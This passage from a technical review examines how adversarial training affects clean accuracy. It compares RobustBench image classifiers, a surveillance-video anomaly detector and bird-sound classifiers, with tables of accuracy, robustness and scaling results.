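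Extra data biases the comparison in the same direction. About a quarter of the robust models on the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks (26.5% and 23.7%) used extra training data, while their ordinary counterparts mostly didn't. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment, extra images raised ordinary accuracy too. Three robust networks on the ℓ2 track beat their matched baseline by 0.17 to 0.40 points, but all three use WideResNet-70-16, while the baseline is a smaller ordinary network with 95.34% clean accuracy. The most accurate of the three also used extra training data. Among exact matches on that track, the smallest loss in clean accuracy is 0.84 points.

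Some entries avoid most of the drop in clean accuracy because adversarial training is only part of their method. The smallest matched drop on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track is 0.11 points, for a classifier that combines a robust WideResNet-70-16 with a ResNet-152 and has 95.23% clean accuracy. Among exact matches on this track, the drop is at least 2.18 points.

How networks get onto the leaderboard also affects the average, but the direction is unclear. The leaderboard ranks networks by robust accuracy at a fixed budget, so a research group has a reason to give up two points of clean accuracy for one point of robustness. Groups also submit their best networks, and a less experienced team might lose more clean accuracy. The averages give a weak network from 2019 the same weight as a leading one from 2024, so they describe the history of the field better than what current methods can do.

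After these corrections, the mean matched drop in clean accuracy is about 8 points for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, 4 for ℓ2 attacks, 14 to 15 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. The ℓ∞ figures for the CIFAR datasets are somewhat lower than most of those Hou and Liu measured with plain PGD training at the same budget, which were 9 to 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 to 20 on CIFAR-100. A lower average is expected because many leaderboard entries use extra data or an improved training method.

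### More robust networks with higher clean accuracy

Raising the budget in a single training recipe makes a network more robust and less accurate on clean images. Across published networks, however, the more robust ones tend to be more accurate on clean images. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, while all 98 average 87.49%. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 74.87% and 66.61%, and on ImageNet 77.94% and 73.12%.

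Larger networks account for some of this, but the pattern also appears among networks with the same architecture. Five CIFAR-100 entries on RobustBench use WideResNet-28-10, so all five can be compared with Bunzel's accuracy of 80.75% for ordinary training.

| Year of the network | Clean | Robust | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.23 | 28.42 | 21.52 |
| 2021 | 62.41 | 32.06 | 18.34 |
| 2022 | 63.66 | 31.08 | 17.09 |
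| 2023 | 72.58 | 38.77 | 8.17 |
| 2023 | 73.85 | 39.18 | 6.90 |

The loss in clean accuracy fell by two thirds while robust accuracy rose by nearly 11 points, with no change in architecture or budget, so much of the early loss was avoidable. The last two networks may owe much of their lead to more training images, since at least one of them was trained on images from a diffusion model. If so, the right baseline would be an ordinary network trained on the same images, and the remaining loss could be somewhat larger than 7 points.

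Training on extra real photographs had a similar effect on a larger network, raising the clean accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 for CIFAR-10 from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. By 2023, another group had reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy with the same architecture.

Making the network bigger also improves both clean and robust accuracy, but each increase in size helps less than the last. Croce and colleagues list several groups of networks that share a method and differ in size. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ConvNeXt networks, a modern convolutional design, in four sizes on ImageNet. Rebuffi and colleagues trained three WideResNets and a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10 and generated images. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

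| Networks, smallest to largest | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt on ImageNet, 4/255 | 72.72 / 49.46 | 74.10 / 52.42 | 75.90 / 56.14 | 77.00 / 57.70 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.53 / 56.66 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.54 / 64.20 | 88.50 / 64.58 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks gain 3.8 points of clean accuracy from the smallest size to WideResNet-28-10, but none from 70 layers to 106. The ConvNeXt networks still gain more than a point at the last increase in size. Normally trained networks usually improve with size too, so the gap in clean accuracy between them and adversarially trained networks shrinks by less than these gains.

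In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness scales and produced the current leader on CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16. Their smaller WideResNet-82-8 scores 93.11% on clean images and 71.59% under attack. The leader is twice as wide and slightly deeper, with four to five times as many weights, and it gains 0.57 points of clean accuracy and 2.12 points of robust accuracy. If each further increase of that kind added as much clean accuracy, it would take two or three more to match the much smaller ordinary networks used as references, which score 94.78% to 95.34%. An ordinary network as large as the resulting model would probably be more accurate than those references, so increasing size alone looks like an inefficient way to close the remaining gap.

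### Published networks on corrupted images

RobustBench also ranks networks by their accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over the corruption types. Its ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.78% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73.46% on corrupted ones. A WideResNet-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, using extra photographs, scores 92.23% and 82.82%. The version for ℓ2 attacks scores 95.74% and 88.23%, beating the ordinary network on both. Size and extra data could explain part of its lead over the ordinary network, but not its lead over the ℓ∞ version, which has the same architecture. The milder ℓ2 budget is probably responsible for that lead.

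Fog remains an exception. On the densest fog in CIFAR-10-C, the ordinary network scored 74.4% on a sample of 1,000 images, while three ℓ∞-trained networks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. One of the three was Carmon and colleagues' network, so training on extra photographs didn't close the gap.

The most relevant ImageNet entry, a WideResNet-50-2 trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, is less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both clean images (68.64% vs. 76.72%) and corrupted ones (36.09% vs. 39.48%). Its drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images is 4.7 points smaller than the ResNet-50's.

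### Video: a clean cost with a budget of half a brightness level

One of the clearest measurements of the cost outside image classification comes from surveillance video. In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find abnormal events, such as fights and accidents, by giving each frame an anomaly score. They measured its performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

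The training videos carry only one label each, normal or abnormal, with nothing to show when the event happens. Training therefore has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on whole-video labels, using the highest anomaly score in each video as the prediction for that video.
2. Use this network to label short chunks of the abnormal videos, add artificial anomalies made by distorting moving regions of normal videos, and train on all of these chunks with ten-step PGD.

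The second stage attacks every chunk because an attack on the whole-video prediction would mostly alter the highest-scoring part. To measure how much adversarial training lowers performance on clean data, Nafez and colleagues also trained the detector without adversarial changes. The table gives AUROC in percent, and the attack uses 1,000 steps of PGD.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Clean cost | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial |
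|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 81.3 |
| ShanghaiTech | 97.4 | 89.5 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 87.1 |
| TAD (traffic) | 93.4 | 85.1 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 77.2 |
| UCF-Crime | 87.8 | 80.2 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 78.7 |
| MSAD | 86.3 | 78.9 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 76.2 |

On UCSD Ped2, the drop in clean performance is barely larger than the spread between runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. On the other four datasets it is 7 to 8 points, although the budget is only 0.5/255, or half a brightness level per pixel value. This budget still allows a large total change because a chunk of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels has about 2.4 million values. The maximum ℓ2 distance is about 3.0, compared with 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255.

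Label errors may cause much of the loss of accuracy on clean images. ShanghaiTech has true labels for every training frame, and Nafez and colleagues used them to train the detector at several perturbation budgets. The attack in this table always has a budget of 0.5/255.

| Training budget | 0 | 0.3/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean AUROC | 98.1% | 96.2% | 95.4% | 68.1% | 63.4% |
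| AUROC under attack | 2.1% | 82.8% | 90.1% | 26.1% | 23.9% |

With true labels, the cost at 0.5/255 is 2.7 points instead of 7.9. Nafez and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes wrong labels more harmful. If the first-stage network has labelled a normal chunk abnormal, the attack makes the chunk look even more normal to the detector, which is still trained to classify it as abnormal. Even with true labels, clean AUROC falls from 83.6% to 71.6% at the same budget on the abnormal test videos alone, where the detector has to find the moment of the event.

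The collapse at 1/255 differs from the usual tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness because the detector loses most of its robustness along with its clean performance. Nafez and colleagues describe training at this budget as unstable.

They also tried a version of TRADES. On the four larger datasets, it raised clean AUROC by 1.6 to 5.0 points and lowered AUROC under attack by 8 to 16 points, so it mostly traded robustness for clean performance. They consider the drop in clean AUROC unavoidable in adversarial training, but their results with true labels suggest that better data could remove a good part of it.

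### Bird sounds: better results on unfamiliar recordings

Adversarial training improved clean results in a study of bird calls. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings that people made by aiming a microphone at a particular bird, and tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in the field. The field recordings were made with different equipment and have more background noise and several species calling at once. The networks receive each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of how much sound is at each pitch over time, so an attack can alter it as it would a photograph.

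The performance measure is class mean average precision, which scores how well the network ranks recordings that contain a given bird species above those that don't, then averages over species. A perfect score is 1. Heinrich and colleagues used data from one field site to choose the budget, testing values from 0.001 to 0.2 on standardized spectrograms. On that data, a ConvNeXt network improved from 0.47 to 0.56 at a budget of 0.1. AudioProtoPNet, which uses the same base network and compares sounds with learned examples of each species, improved from 0.49 to 0.59 at budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

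These gains are probably flattering, because the same site helped to choose the settings. Tests with a budget of 0.1 on seven other datasets gave smaller ones:

| Test dataset | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PER | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| NES | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| UHH | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
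| HSN | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| NBP | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SSW | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| SNE | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Performance fell in only one of the 14 comparisons, by 0.01. Heinrich and colleagues also tried attacks that change the network's internal representation as much as possible instead of raising its loss. Training on these gave smaller mean gains, of 0.01 for ConvNeXt and 0.03 for AudioProtoPNet.

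They suggest that adversarial training helps most where the test recordings differ most from the training recordings. To test this, they used a separate bird-sound network to estimate that difference for each of the seven datasets. The rank correlation between the difference and the gain from adversarial training was 0.43 for ordinary attacks and 0.75 for attacks on the internal representation. With only seven datasets, neither correlation is statistically significant at the two-sided 5% level, so the idea is plausible but unproven.

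It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from the adversarial inputs. The training method, TRADES-AWP, combines TRADES with small harmful changes to the network's weights, which also improve its generalization to new data. The ordinary networks were trained with neither. Training a network with the weight changes alone would show how much the adversarial inputs add.

### What separates the cases

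The "clean" test recordings in the bird-sound study contain no adversarial perturbations, but they come from a different domain than the training recordings, so the test is more like ImageNet-C than like the clean CIFAR-10 test set. The gains are consistent with the earlier finding that mild adversarial training can help on noisy images, but they don't show whether the same networks would lose accuracy on new recordings from the training domain.

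A change of domain can't be the whole explanation, since Hou and Liu's news classifier lost almost nothing on text from its own domain. The amount of robustness gained also matters. The bird-sound networks were trained with a one-step attack at a budget of 0.1, but PGD attacks on their predictions at half that budget removed more than 99% of their performance. At 0.01, a tenth of the training budget, AudioProtoPNet kept 15% of its performance, compared with 3% after ordinary training. The video detectors on the four larger datasets kept at least 90% of their clean AUROC under attack, but lost 7 to 8 points on clean data. AdvProp on ImageNet resembles the bird-sound case, because its clean branch gains accuracy but has almost no robustness.

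How well the ordinary network performs may also matter. The bird-sound networks gained most on PER and SSW, where ordinary training scored 0.25 and 0.37, and nothing or almost nothing on NBP, where it scored 0.68. But they also gained nothing on UHH, where ordinary training scored about as low as on PER, so a low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain.

To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could train the bird-sound networks with several PGD steps and test them on new recordings from both the training source and the field. If robustness is what lowers accuracy, performance on recordings from the training source should fall as the networks become harder to attack, even if it still rises on the field recordings.
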